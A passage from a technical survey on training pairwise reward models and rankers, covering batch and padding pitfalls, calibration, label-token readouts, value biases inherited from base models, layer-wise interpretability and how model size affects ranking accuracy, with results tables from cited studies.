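WorldPM was trained on 200 times as many pairs as Christian and colleagues' models, but with only a sixth as many updates. Each update averages the gradient across 10,000 pairs, which cancels out much of the noise in the votes. A dataset of 77,000 pairs would allow only about eight updates per pass at that batch size, so a small dataset needs small batches.

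Wang and colleagues report that larger batches worked better across the range from 2,500 to 40,000 pairs. But they trained for 256 updates at every batch size, so the largest batches also gave the model 16 times as much data as the smallest. The test therefore doesn't show that large batches are better for a fixed set of pairs.

The learning rate seems to require less careful tuning. Wang and colleagues got similar results with 0.000001, 0.000003 and 0.00001, and the InstructGPT team found that changing their rate of 0.000009 by up to 50% made little difference. Huang and colleagues used one rate for every stage and model size without tuning it.

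Some published settings were chosen for reasons other than ranking quality. Huang and colleagues switched off dropout because it disrupts the reinforcement learning that follows, and kept it off in the reward model for consistency. Suganthan and colleagues, who only wanted accurate classifiers and rankers, found that dropout helped. Christian and colleagues gave Gemma and Llama identical settings to compare them fairly, so those settings work but may not be the best for either model.

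### Mistakes and how they show

Many errors in training a ranker don't stop the program. It still produces a number for every text, and the numbers often look reasonable.

An untrained head ranks responses no better than chance, so the first batches should have a loss near 0.69 and an accuracy near 50%. A much higher loss suggests that the head's starting weights are too large. Huang and colleagues draw them at random with a standard deviation of 1/√(d + 1), where d is the length of h. When d is 4,096, this is about 0.016, which gives starting scores with a spread of roughly 1 if the numbers in h are about 1 in size. They also found that OpenAI's original paper omits the square root by mistake. Following the paper instead of the code would make the starting weights 64 times too small at this size, and the layers below the head would at first receive a correspondingly weak gradient.

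In a padded batch, the last position of a shorter text is padding, so a score read there is meaningless. Lambert's example code finds the last real token by counting the real tokens and subtracting one. This works when the padding comes after the text. If the padding comes first, a text of 100 tokens padded to 150 occupies positions 50 to 149 (counting from zero), and the code reads position 99, in the middle of the text.

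Huang and colleagues instead take the score from the token just before the first padding token. This fails under the common shortcut of using the end token as the padding token, because the program then treats the real end token as padding and takes the score from the last word. Scores at other positions can be very different. In one of their examples, they ran from −4.87 at the first token of the summary to 0.65 at the end token. A response without an end token, perhaps because it hit a length limit, has no properly trained score.

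A simple test of padding is to score the same text alone and then in a batch with longer ones. The two scores should be almost identical. When Huang and colleagues switched between padding before and after the text, and adjusted the code correctly, the average score of their largest model changed by only 0.0005.

Programs often shorten long inputs by cutting tokens from the end, where the response is. If the prompt alone fills the limit, both members of the pair become the same text and get the same score. The loss is then ln 2, or about 0.69, and the gradients cancel, so the model learns nothing from the pair. The average loss may still look normal because this affects only long prompts, but counting the pairs with identical scores will reveal the problem. Huang and colleagues instead remove whole paragraphs from the end of the post until the prompt fits within 512 tokens, keeping "TL;DR:"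 and the summary intact.

A document may be too long for a reranker to process in full, and a higher token limit can improve ranking but lengthen training. Ma and colleagues kept the first 2,048 tokens, enough to fit 77% of MS MARCO's full-length documents completely. Raising the limit from 512 to 2,048 improved the ranking score from 0.485 to 0.503. Raising it again to 4,096 added only 0.003 and increased the training time from four days to eight.

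The pairwise loss doesn't set a zero point for the scores, so two equally good models can have very different average scores. Huang and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model with four random seeds. Its average score on validation pairs had a standard deviation of 2.4 across seeds, while its accuracy stayed close to 66.9%. After training, they set the zero point by scoring a set of human-written summaries and adjusting the constant b until the mean score was 0. This doesn't change any ranking, but a positive score then means the model rates a summary above the average human-written one.

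## What training changes relative to the base model

A language model can rank texts without being trained to, because it assigns every text a probability. In the DialogRPT tests, DialoGPT's probabilities barely predicted votes, but DialoGPT was a small model and its training had not favoured good replies over bad ones. A trained ranker has less room to improve on a base model that is stronger or has had extra training on good examples.

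### Learning to rank against learning to imitate

Askell and colleagues compared ranking text by a model's probabilities with ranking it by a learned score. For each task, they fine-tuned one copy of a pretrained model to imitate the better text in each pair, and another copy to score that text above the worse one. They repeated this with models from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. The imitation-trained copy ranked texts by their average log-probability per token. Averaging keeps long texts from ranking lower just because they are long, and it made the imitation results much better.

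The scorers did clearly better on three tasks with graded answers: choosing the better of two summaries, choosing the most sensible ending in HellaSwag, and deciding which of two situations is more pleasant for the person in it. Their lead on these tasks tended to grow with model size. On six tasks where an answer is either right or wrong, four of them about ethics, the two methods did about equally well.

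Askell and colleagues find it fairly intuitive that ranking has more advantage over imitation with graded data than with right-or-wrong data. With graded data, a developer can imitate either the few best examples or many examples that are only better than an alternative, and the better of two poor summaries is still poor. A ranking loss uses only the difference between the two. With right-or-wrong data, every good example is fully good, so imitating all of them does no harm.

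The largest experiment with right-or-wrong answers used about 500,000 Python functions. The models wrote eight versions of each function, and the researchers ran each function's tests to see which versions worked. They then generated 100 versions of each unseen function and checked how often the top-ranked one was correct. Ranking by score and ranking by probability worked about equally well. With some models, the scorer's top choice did not improve steadily as the number of candidates increased, which the researchers count as a failure of robustness.

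The tie with imitation may be due as much to the tasks as to the kind of label. Imitation had a head start on the code because the models had already trained on Python, and on Lambada because predicting the missing last word of a passage is almost exactly what pretraining teaches. The mathematics checkers of Cobbe and colleagues, which did beat imitation, learned from thousands of times less data. The two kinds of task are also hard to separate, since code either passes a test or fails it, but its quality is a matter of degree.

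### Asking an untuned model directly

The imitation models had trained on the same data as the scorers, so that comparison doesn't measure the gain over an untuned model. In *Large Decision Models*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured that gain for a label-token readout. Their prompt contains a text, a question and a list of lettered options, with the letters as labels. They trained LoRA adapters with cross-entropy on the correct letter, shuffling the options each time.

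The trained models are instruction-tuned Qwen3.5 models further tuned on about 44,000 examples. The table gives average accuracy on four development sets, which mix established tests with newly written decision tasks.

| Model size | Untuned | Tuned on 1/16 of the data | Tuned on all the data | Full gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8B | 50.9 | 60.8 | 66.7 | +15.8 |
| 2B | 59.9 | 68.3 | 73.0 | +13.1 |
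| 4B | 72.1 | 76.9 | 79.9 | +7.8 |
| 9B | 76.0 | 81.2 | 81.9 | +5.9 |
| 27B | 84.3 | not run | 86.6 | +2.3 |

The untuned readout reaches 76% of the tuned accuracy at the smallest size and 97% at the largest. These percentages somewhat overstate how close the untuned models come to the tuned ones, because guessing also gets some questions right. If guessing scored 30%, the smallest untuned model would have 57% of the tuned model's lead over guessing, and the largest would have 96%. Chen and colleagues ran each size once, and some of the training data came from the same sources as the tests, so the exact gains from tuning are uncertain.

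Training changed the weights of the larger models slightly more than was best for accuracy. Shrinking this change to 65% of its size after training raised accuracy from 81.9 to 82.6 at 9 billion parameters and from 86.6 to 87.4 at 27 billion, but lowered it for the two smallest models.

Tuning can make a strong model worse. On a public benchmark of 13 tasks, an untuned Gemma 4 with 31 billion parameters scored 77.8%. The tuned versions in the main comparison, none of which were trained on the benchmark's sources, scored between 75.3% and 76.6%. Much of the drop came from the task of rating summaries for relevance, where accuracy fell from 42.5% to 29.6% with the broadest training recipe.

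Chen and colleagues found that training gave small gains at large sizes, whereas Askell and colleagues found that the advantage of scoring over imitation grew with size. The results may differ because the two studies measured the untrained model's judgement differently. A summary's probability reflects how likely someone is to write it, and a dull summary can be very likely. Asking an instruction-tuned model about the summary gets a judgement of its quality. Most of Chen and colleagues' tests also have a correct answer, so their result may not carry over to human preferences.

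### Why a new output layer is not enough

If the largest models need little tuning, training only the part that reads the last vector might be enough. Chen and colleagues tried this with Qwen3.5-9B, training the 26 output vectors for the option letters (about 106,000 numbers) and freezing everything below. They searched 120 combinations of settings for this version but used one fixed combination for LoRA, which trains about 40 million numbers.

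| Test | Untuned | Output vectors only | LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Established multiple-choice tests | 66.1 | 66.2 | 71.6 |
| Workflow decisions with AI labels | 63.5 | 64.9 | 72.2 |
| New decision tasks with AI labels | 52.5 | 52.2 | 66.1 |
| Eight other human-labelled datasets | 69.4 | 69.5 | 75.0 |

The shuffled options probably explain much of this. Because "B" has no fixed meaning, the new output vectors can only improve how the model's choice of letter is read off, and the existing ones already do that well. The layers below match the text to an option. If they match it to the wrong one, the last vector points to the wrong letter, and new output vectors can't reliably correct that.

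A head on frozen layers also does poorly when its output has a fixed meaning. In *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024) trained rankers from an instruction-tuned Gemma with 2 billion parameters. A small nonlinear head on the frozen network ranked 63.9% of held-out pairs correctly after training on 40,000 preference pairs, and 63.8% after training on 400,000. The extra data helped only when training also changed the layers below the head, and accuracy then rose from 68.8% to 72.1%.

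### What tuning does to confidence

Training changes the model's probabilities as well as its choices. Expected calibration error, a common measure of calibration, groups predictions by confidence and averages the gaps between each group's average confidence and its accuracy. If a model is 90% confident on a group of questions and gets 70% of them right, that group's error is 20 points.

Temperature scaling, the usual correction, divides every logit by a single constant, T, which the developer fits on separate labelled examples. With two options and a logit gap of 6, the model's confidence is 99.8%. A T of 3 reduces the gap to 2 and the confidence to 88%. This doesn't change the order of the options, so accuracy stays the same. The same division works on the score gaps of a pairwise ranker.

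The table gives the error on established multiple-choice tests before and after this correction. "Ordinary tuning" made 2.9 passes over 22,400 examples. "Broad tuning" made one pass over the same examples plus 31,700 more varied tasks and 10,300 tasks with labels from a reasoning model. Both used about the same number of updates.

| Model | Untuned | Ordinary tuning | Broad tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
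| Qwen3.5-9B | 17.0 → 6.4 | 23.8 → 4.3 | 9.7 → 3.0 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 6.2 → 4.6 | 18.5 → 5.7 | 8.9 → 4.5 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 22.0 → 5.4 | 22.1 → 5.4 | 20.7 → 5.4 |

Ordinary tuning made both Qwen models much more overconfident, apparently because they trained on the same data repeatedly. In a separate experiment with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, calibration error was 9.6 after one pass, 15.3 after longer training and 22.9 after the longest run. Average accuracy over three of the development sets went from 75.7% to 75.5% and then 73.5%. Calibration worsened well before accuracy did, as one would expect from how the loss behaves when a model overfits.

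Gemma's untuned readout gave its first choice a probability of at least 99% on 99.4% of questions, and no kind of tuning changed this much. Gemma needed a temperature of 10 to 12, compared with 1.1 to 3.4 for the Qwen models. Temperature scaling removed most of the calibration error in every case, and the fitted temperatures also worked on held-out test sets. Chen and colleagues fitted them on 1,256 labelled examples, so a developer who wants usable probabilities should set aside some labelled data for this.

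### Where written reasoning is still better

A readout must produce its answer in one pass, but the same model can often do better if it first writes out its reasoning, as a generative judge does. Chen and colleagues compared the broadly tuned readout with untuned models that reason before answering.

| Test | Model | Untuned readout | Tuned readout | Untuned, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
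| New tasks, AI labels | Qwen3.5-9B | 52.5 | 66.8 | 92.0 |
| | Qwen3.8-27B | 68.3 | 78.2 | 97.8 |
| | Gemma 4 31B | 77.2 | 80.8 | 98.8 |
| Eight datasets, human labels | Qwen3.5-9B | 69.4 | 74.9 | 76.3 |
| | Qwen3.8-27B | 73.2 | 77.0 | 76.0 |
| | Gemma 4 31B | 79.2 | 80.2 | 80.9 |

Tuning closes most or all of the gap on the human-labelled data, but reasoning is far ahead on the new tasks. AI models wrote and labelled those tasks, so a reasoning model's answers may match the labels partly because it follows the same conventions. But the tasks also involve chains of rules, dates and sums, where one would expect reasoning to help.

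The clearest case is arithmetic with dates and amounts. On 161 such questions from the development data, untuned Gemma scored 61.5% with a readout and 100% with reasoning. The readout's wrong answers were typically off by one day or a few dollars. Written reasoning lets the model use each intermediate result as input to the next step, while a single pass must fit the whole calculation into a fixed number of layers. Chen and colleagues don't claim this is a hard limit of the architecture.

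Reasoning lowered accuracy on some judgements about language. With reasoning, Qwen3.8-27B fell from 85.7% to 69.6% on CommitmentBank, which tests whether a speaker is committed to a statement, though the test had only 56 questions. People accept that someone who "seemed tongue-tied" couldn't speak, but the model tends to reject this as unproven when it reasons. On 1,026 ratings of quality, the task closest to a reward model's, untuned Gemma did slightly worse with reasoning (64.2% against 65.8%).

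Training the readout on a reasoning model's final answers passes on little of the benefit. For Qwen3.5-9B, adding such answers to ordinary tuning raised accuracy on the new tasks from 64.5% to 66.5%, far below 92.0%. Using reasoning only for uncertain cases, where the top two options have similar logits, may be more effective. Chen and colleagues set a threshold that would send 30% of their validation questions to the reasoning model. On three development sets, this recovered a median of 92% of reasoning's advantage while generating 27% to 58% as many tokens. It can also save a lot of time, since a tuned readout with Gemma took about 0.04 seconds, compared with 7.4 seconds for reasoning.

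### Values that come from the base model

The head of a reward model starts untrained, but its input vectors come from a network that has already learned a lot about which words occur together. Two rankers built on different base models can therefore train on the same feedback and still produce different rankings for questions the feedback barely covers.

*Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) describes a simple way to look for such disagreements. Ten public reward models scored every token in their vocabularies as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Models built on Llama 3 have about 128,000 tokens, and those built on Gemma have about 256,000. Scoring every token takes many runs of the model, but it identifies the highest- and lowest-scoring one-token answers with certainty.

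A small Gemma-based ranker gave its highest scores to variations of "love", along with words such as "felicity" and "wonder". A Llama-based ranker from the same developer, trained on the same preference data, gave its highest scores to variations of "freedom". The Gemma ranker gave its lowest scores mostly to slurs and words for violence, but also to "pathologist" and "blacks". The researchers suspect that training for harmlessness caused words for groups of people to score low. Such words often appear in abusive text, and a ranker may learn to penalise the word instead of the abuse.

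In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian and colleagues tested the love and freedom contrast more systematically. They used a psychological dictionary that sorts words into "agency" (freedom, success, ability) and "communion" (love, family, friendship). They also used 54 versions of the question, half of them about the worst thing instead of the best. Llama-based rankers placed agency words higher than Gemma-based ones did, and communion words lower. The pattern reversed for questions about the worst thing. The effect was medium-sized.

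This lean is relative, though. The top ten answers of the Llama-based rankers contained an average of 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words. For the Gemma-based rankers, the figures were 5 and 0.

The same lean appears in the base models' own probabilities, both in instruction-tuned versions and in versions with pretraining only. To compare two models over the whole vocabulary, Christian and colleagues computed for each token

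difference = ½ (p + q) × (log q − log p)

where p is the probability from Gemma and q the probability from Llama. The first factor keeps out tokens that neither model would ever produce. If a junk token has a probability of one in a trillion under Gemma and one in a billion under Llama, the difference in logs is 6.9, but the weighted result is almost zero. A word that goes from 10% to 40% gets 0.35. With the small models that the researchers later trained as rankers, "Freedom" came out at the very top and "Love" second from the bottom, just above a formatting mark. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models, and the gap tended to be wider for larger models.

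Public rankers differ in many ways besides their base models, so Christian and colleagues also trained their own from Gemma and Llama, using the same data and settings for both. On the Skywork data, about 77,000 pairs, the gap between the two rankers narrowed over the first 4,000 updates and then stayed roughly constant for the remaining 5,600. Training moved the rankers towards each other by raising Gemma's scores for words such as "choice" and lowering them for "neighbors" and "volunteers", while raising Llama's for "families" and lowering them for "accuracy".

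In runs with 13,000 to 106,000 pairs, the gap shrank as the amount of data increased, and it took roughly 100,000 pairs to remove most of it. The source of the data made little difference. However, rankers trained from Qwen models leaned towards communion even more than Gemma's, and they still differed from both other families after 100,000 pairs.

This persistence is likely because few preference pairs depend on whether love is better than freedom. Training on a pair of answers about a coding error doesn't push the network to rank those words differently. If so, covering the values in question matters more than the amount of feedback, and a developer could write pairs about them directly. The experiments don't test this explanation, and they used LoRA, which may change the base model less than full fine-tuning would.

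One-word answers are also very different from what rankers ordinarily score, though longer answers found by automated search gave similar results in the 2025 study. The later study did not train a chat model with these rankers, so it does not show whether the model's answers would pick up the lean. A benchmark is unlikely to reveal the lean, since rankers with opposite leans have both scored near the top of RewardBench.

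### What a new score head can damage

Inheriting from the base model also has advantages, and training can destroy some of what was useful. The problem starts with the random score head. For the better response in a pair, the gradient of the ranking loss with respect to its vector is

−(1 − sigmoid(g)) × w

where g is the score gap and w is the head's weights. The first updates therefore push the vectors of better responses along w, and those of worse responses the opposite way. But w is random at that point, so the network begins to rearrange its vectors around an arbitrary direction. On texts like the training data, the head and the layers below adjust to each other. Vectors for unfamiliar texts shift as well, and nothing in the loss checks whether they end up in a sensible place.

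The ranking loss doesn't involve the base model's output layer, so training can move the hidden vectors until that layer can no longer turn them into fluent text. Losing fluency doesn't in itself matter to someone who only wants scores, but it suggests that the network has lost knowledge that would have helped it judge new material.

Yang and colleagues try to prevent this by keeping the output layer next to the score head, so that both read the same vector. Their loss is

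total = (1 − α) × ranking loss + α × text loss

where α sets the balance. They tried three text losses. Two are versions of DPO, and the third and simplest is

text loss = −log sigmoid(β × log π(better response | prompt))

where π is the probability from the output layer and β is a constant. This loss falls as the better response becomes more probable, so the vectors must stay useful for writing good responses while they become useful for scoring them. Askell and colleagues had found a similar combination helpful in preference pretraining.

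Yang and colleagues derive the text losses by assuming a chat model that searches for responses the ranker scores too highly, then solving for the ranker that best withstands this search. The practical method drops the strict link between ranker and chat model that the derivation requires, so the derivation is better read as a motivation for the method than as a guarantee.

The table gives accuracy for the 2-billion-parameter Gemma, with and without the simplest text loss. HHH-Alignment tests for helpful, honest and harmless answers, and MT-Bench contains human choices between chatbot answers. Neither closely resembles the training data.

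| Test | 40K pairs, plain | 40K pairs, with text loss | 400K pairs, plain | 400K pairs, with text loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out pairs from the training source | 68.8 | 71.5 | 72.1 | 73.2 |
| HHH-Alignment | 70.3 | 78.7 | 73.4 | 79.8 |
| MT-Bench | 69.1 | 73.0 | 71.2 | 73.4 |

The gains are larger on unfamiliar data than on data from the training source, which is consistent with the text loss protecting what the base model had learned. The gains are also larger when there is less feedback. With 40,000 pairs, the method beat an average over three separately trained rankers on all three tests, using a fraction of the compute. However, the text loss also gives the network extra training on good responses, and we can't tell from these accuracy figures how much of the gain comes from that training and how much from protecting what the base model had learned.

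A plain ranker built on an instruction-tuned Mistral with 7 billion parameters scored 68.2% on RewardBench after training on 40,000 pairs, while a version with a linear head and the text loss scored 78.3%. Most of the gain came from reasoning questions, where accuracy rose from 57.9% to 82.5%. The plain ranker may have been unusually poor on these questions, since label smoothing, a simple method that discourages extreme confidence, also raised accuracy on them to 79.7%. In a full fine-tuning run with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, the text loss gave 87.0%, compared with 84.7% for an existing ranker that used the same base model and data. This smaller gain is probably a better guide to what a developer with plenty of feedback can expect.

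Protecting the base model's knowledge may also preserve its biases. Yang and colleagues used this method to train both the Gemma ranker that put "love" at the top and the Llama ranker that put "freedom" there. Christian and colleagues found a wide gap between such rankers even after more than 630,000 training pairs. In their own runs, a sixth as many pairs had removed most of the gap. The text loss is an obvious possible explanation, but the training data also differed, and nobody has yet trained matched rankers with and without the text loss to compare their biases. Until someone does, a developer who uses the method should compare rankers from at least two model families on questions of value.

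### Where the network computes the preference

*reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) examines which layers produce the score in two reward models, each with 8 billion parameters and 32 layers. One is from Skywork, and the other, ArmoRM, combines scores for 19 separate qualities. Each layer adds its output to a running vector, and the head multiplies the final vector by w to produce the score. Multiplying the running vector by w after any earlier layer therefore shows what the score would be if the network stopped there.

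For each of about 695 pairs from RewardBench, Nadaf recorded how far up the network the score gap first reached half its final size. This happened about 90% of the way up in the Skywork model, in every question category. In ArmoRM the average was between 64% and 78%, with wide variation between pairs. The last feed-forward layer was among the ten largest contributors to the gap in at least 96% of pairs in the three main categories.

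This seems to place the judgement in the last few layers, but a second test gave different results. Nadaf replaced one component's output on the better response with its output on the worse response, and measured how much the score changed. On a helpfulness pair in the Skywork model, replacing the first feed-forward layer's output changed the score by 30 points, while replacing the last layers' outputs changed it very little. On a correctness pair, the largest effects came from attention between a quarter and a half of the way up the model. Across components, the two measures had an average rank correlation of −0.26 in the Skywork model and −0.03 in ArmoRM.

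Neither measure alone can locate the preference. Applying w to an early layer shows only whether the judgement already lies along w, and the network could represent it in another direction until the last layers convert it. Replacing the first layer's output is almost the same as replacing the words, so a large effect is expected there. The network could plausibly compare the text with what makes a good answer in the middle layers, but the replacement test used only six pairs, one per category, which is too few to establish this.

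Nadaf also added directions for six concepts, including agreement and verbosity, to the Skywork model's vectors, and the score rose linearly. Each slope was about 2.9 times the direction's alignment with w. This is close to what the head's arithmetic alone would produce, so the test adds little to what the alignments already show. Confidence and hedging both raised the score even though they are near opposites, which suggests that the directions capture something broader than the concepts they are named after.

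Nadaf took these measurements only on finished rankers. Running them on the original Llama models, with the same w, would show which layers fine-tuning changed and which already separated good answers from bad ones.

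## How model size affects ranking quality

Tuning improves a large model less than a small one, as the label-token readouts showed, but the large model usually still ranks better. Extra parameters help a lot with judging facts and code, but much less with predicting which of two answers people will prefer.

### Early measurements

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI (2020) gave an early estimate of how much model size affects accuracy in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, a study of summarising Reddit posts that Huang and colleagues later reproduced. The OpenAI team trained seven reward models with 160 million to 13 billion parameters. Doubling the size of the model raised its accuracy on held-out comparisons by about 1.8 percentage points, and doubling the amount of feedback raised it by about 1.1. At those rates, matching the effect of doubling the model would take about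 three times as many comparisons.

Going from 160 million parameters to 13 billion is a little over six doublings, so it should add about 11 points. Gains like that can't go on for long, because people disagree about which summary is better, and even the researchers agreed with each other on only 73% of comparisons.

*Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju et al., 2021) tested whether a ranker could make up for a smaller generator. It used GPT-3 models with 6 billion and 175 billion parameters on GSM8K, a set of 8,500 school mathematics problems introduced in the same paper. The generator wrote 100 solutions to each test problem, and a verifier of the same size picked one. This improved the results about as much as making the generator 30 times larger, which is roughly the difference between the 6 billion and 175 billion parameter models.

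Using the 6-billion-parameter model saves parameters but not computation. Generating 100 solutions with it takes more than three times as much computation as generating one with the 175-billion-parameter model, and running the verifier on all 100 adds more.

Cobbe and colleagues also varied the sizes of the generator and verifier separately. A large generator with a small verifier did much better than a small generator with a large verifier. They suggest that the verifier often relies on rough signs of a bad solution rather than checking the reasoning thoroughly, which would explain why a small one is nearly good enough. Verifier size did help when data was scarce, since larger verifiers needed fewer training problems to beat ordinary fine-tuning.

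### One dataset, three sizes

Wang and colleagues trained WorldPM at three sizes, 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters, on the same 15 million pairs from Stack Exchange. All three versions started from Qwen2.5 models and used the same learning rate and batch size. The team tracked the Bradley–Terry loss on 12 test sets during training.

| Kind of test | 1.5B | 7B | 72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws (3 sets) | Loss falls | Loss falls | Loss falls |
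| Right answers (6 sets) | No improvement on any set | Falls slightly on two, rises on some harder ones | Falls on all six |
| Opinions (3 sets) | No lasting fall | No lasting fall | No lasting fall |

The tests with planted flaws contain answers that look good but include a factual error, wander off topic or leave something out. On these tests, loss fell as a power law at every model size, so each doubling of the training data cut it by about the same proportion. Wang and colleagues conclude that reward models' well-known tendency to favor polished but wrong answers may come from too little training data.

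The tests with right answers cover code, mathematics, knowledge and following instructions. The 7-billion-parameter model improved a little on basic Python problems and the instruction test, but its loss went up on a harder code test and on GPQA, a set of very hard science questions. Only the largest model improved on all of these tests.

A likely reason is that models can learn different things from the same vote. A model that can distinguish a valid proof from an invalid one can learn that voters prefer valid proofs. If it can't distinguish them, it has to fit the vote using a feature it can detect, such as length, which may not predict the vote on the next pair.

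Wang and colleagues describe the result on right answers as emergence, a term for abilities that appear only in larger models. Their three model sizes are too far apart to show where the ability appears or how suddenly, with a tenfold gap between the second and third. They also report a "moment of epiphany" in the largest model's training, when the loss dropped abruptly after about 12.6 million pairs, just as the gradients spiked. They take this as a sign that the model had learned a better way to represent preferences, but it happened once in one run, so it is hard to interpret.

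The opinion tests use choices made by Chatbot Arena users, HelpSteer2's trained annotators and GPT-4. On these tests, the loss soon levelled off or rose as training continued. The 7- and 72-billion-parameter models had similar results, but the smallest model's were clearly different.

### Length and formatting

Wang and colleagues suspect that style explains part of the trouble with opinions. Early on, WorldPM was 82% accurate when the better answer was longer but only 57% accurate when it was shorter, so it chose longer answers too often. If the longer answer is better in 60% of pairs, the model picks it in 0.6 × 82% + 0.4 × 43%, or about 66% of pairs. Raising the 57% to 70% while the 82% stays the same would lower that share to 61%, close to the correct 60%.

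The real data followed this pattern. The team measured how strongly the model's choices correlated with length and with the amount of formatting, such as lists and headings. Voters tended to choose longer answers, but the model had a stronger tendency to do so. The model's tendency weakened with more training and was weaker in larger models.

Learning to rely less on length can lower a ranker's score on a test of people's opinions. If Chatbot Arena users like long answers more than Stack Exchange voters do, the ranker will disagree with the Arena users more often, even if it has become better at judging content.

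To separate the two effects, the team combined the ranker's score with measures of style:

adjusted gap = α × score gap + β × style difference

The style difference covers length, lists, headings and bold text, each with its own β. The length difference is (L_A − L_B) / (L_A + L_B), which is then rescaled. An answer of 300 tokens against one of 100 gets 0.5 before rescaling. The team fitted α and β to the annotators' choices separately for each ranker and test. If α were 1, the β for length were 2 and the length difference were 0.5, an answer that the ranker scored 0.6 lower than its rival would end up 0.4 ahead because of its length.

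The adjustment in effect gives every ranker the annotators' taste in style, so the remaining differences reflect how well the rankers judge everything else. It made little difference on HelpSteer2, whose annotators had followed strict guidelines. On the other two tests it lowered the loss considerably, and by more for larger and longer-trained models. After the adjustment, the 72-billion-parameter model was ahead of the 7-billion-parameter one, except on GPT-4's choices, where it was still slightly behind.

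More training still didn't help. Overconfidence doesn't explain this, because fitting α already corrects for scores that are too spread out. Wang and colleagues don't settle on an explanation, but they suspect that forum voters and the annotators differ in ways other than length and formatting, the only factors they controlled for.

The two larger models also chose the best of 256 answers written by a small chat model, and an AI judged the winners. The 72-billion-parameter ranker chose shorter answers and did clearly better on Arena Hard, whose judge is instructed to value conciseness. On AlpacaEval, whose judge simply picks the better output, it did better only after a correction for length. The best amount of training also varied, from about 0.6 million pairs for the larger ranker on AlpacaEval to 10 million on Arena Hard. Differences in what the tests reward therefore explain part of the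 apparent limit on the gains from size.

Results for the Skywork-Reward-V2 models support the idea that larger rankers depend less on style. Liu and colleagues tested the models on RM-Bench, which has plainer and more elaborate versions of the same right and wrong answers. The table gives pairwise accuracy.

| Ranker | Style favours the right answer | Same style | Style favours the wrong answer |
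|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V2, Qwen3 0.6B | 90.3 | 78.0 | 54.8 |
| Skywork V2, Qwen3 1.7B | 93.0 | 83.4 | 59.7 |
| Skywork V2, Qwen3 4B | 92.1 | 84.7 | 67.9 |
| Skywork V2, Qwen3 8B | 91.9 | 85.7 | 70.1 |
| Skywork V2, Llama 3.1 8B | 97.0 | 95.0 | 86.5 |
| INF-ORM, Llama 3.1 70B | 92.1 | 80.0 | 54.0 |

Within the Qwen family, model size makes almost no difference when stylistic cues favor the right answer, but it makes a 15-point difference when they favor the wrong one. However, the 70-billion-parameter ranker in the last row, which comes from another developer and was trained on other data, is as easy to mislead as the smallest model in the table.

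### Size against data and base model

Wang and colleagues fine-tuned both the 7-billion-parameter and 72-billion-parameter models on the same three preference datasets, which shows how much a tenfold increase in size helps with different amounts of feedback. The first two columns of results are for models fine-tuned on HelpSteer2's 7,000 pairs, first without and then with WorldPM's earlier training on votes. The last column is for models fine-tuned on RLHFlow's 800,000 pairs without that earlier training. Each cell gives the smaller model's accuracy and then the larger model's, after the adjustment for style.

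| Test | 7K pairs | 7K pairs after WorldPM | 800K pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena users | 63.3 → 64.8 | 64.9 → 66.7 | 66.2 → 68.1 |
| Knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 63.6 → 70.2 | 66.5 → 75.0 | 68.0 → 79.0 |
| Mathematics (PPE) | 71.0 → 69.9 | 71.6 → 77.2 | 79.0 → 79.4 |
| Code (RM-Bench) | 57.7 → 60.8 | 61.0 → 69.3 | 65.4 → 72.2 |
| Harmlessness (RMB) | 72.7 → 69.4 | 74.0 → 70.3 | 62.9 → 60.5 |

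The larger model scores 7 to 11 points higher on knowledge but at most 2 points higher on predicting which replies Chatbot Arena users chose. That makes sense, since a ranker needs some knowledge of chemistry to detect a false statement about it, and small models contain less knowledge. Predicting which of two friendly replies a user will pick requires much less knowledge.

With only 7,000 training pairs, the larger model scores slightly higher on code and no higher on mathematics. Size helps much more on both if the model has trained on votes first, so a large model seems to need enough feedback before its abilities improve its scores. More feedback can also outweigh size, as the 7-billion-parameter model with 800,000 pairs beats the 72-billion-parameter model with 7,000 on three of these tests, though it loses on knowledge and harmlessness.

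Harmlessness is the exception, with the larger model doing worse in every column. It also did worse after training on UltraFeedback, with or without WorldPM. On RewardBench's safety questions, however, it did better in four of the six comparisons and tied in another.

Liu and colleagues cover a wider range of small sizes. They trained every Skywork-Reward-V2 model below on the same 26 million curated pairs. The best-of-N test, from RMB, measures how well a ranker picks the best response, averaged over helpfulness and harmlessness.

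| Ranker | Best-of-N (RMB) | Average of seven benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 68.8 | 70.9 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 72.1 | 75.2 |
| Qwen3 4B | 74.9 | 77.8 |
| Qwen3 8B | 76.2 | 79.3 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 70.6 | 72.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 75.3 | 77.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 82.5 | 85.8 |
| Previous version, Llama 3.1 8B | 58.7 | 69.1 |
| Previous version, Gemma 2 27B | 61.5 | 71.2 |

Increasing the Qwen rankers from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters raises their score on the best-of-N test by 7.4 points, or about 2 points per doubling. Switching from Qwen to Llama at 8 billion parameters adds 6.3 points. The change of data has the largest effect. The previous 8-billion-parameter ranker, which used the same base model with a much smaller dataset, scored 23.8 points lower. Even the smallest new ranker beats the previous 27-billion-parameter ranker by more than 7 points.

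Developers should therefore try more than one model family at their chosen size before paying for a larger model. But these results come from a single dataset, and the best family may depend on the data.

Harmlessness scores rose with size here, from 69.1 to 75.8 across the Qwen models on the best-of-N test. This test and the one in the previous table both come from RMB, so the decline that Wang and colleagues saw is probably due to what their models learned from the feedback rather than size itself. If the feedback teaches a mistaken idea of harm, a larger model can learn it more thoroughly.

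The gains were uneven across skills, as they were for WorldPM. On RewardBench 2, a harder successor to RewardBench, the Qwen rankers' scores rose with model size from 58.2 to 79.8 on factual accuracy and from 84.4 to 94.0 on safety, but only from 71.6 to 77.0 on mathematics.

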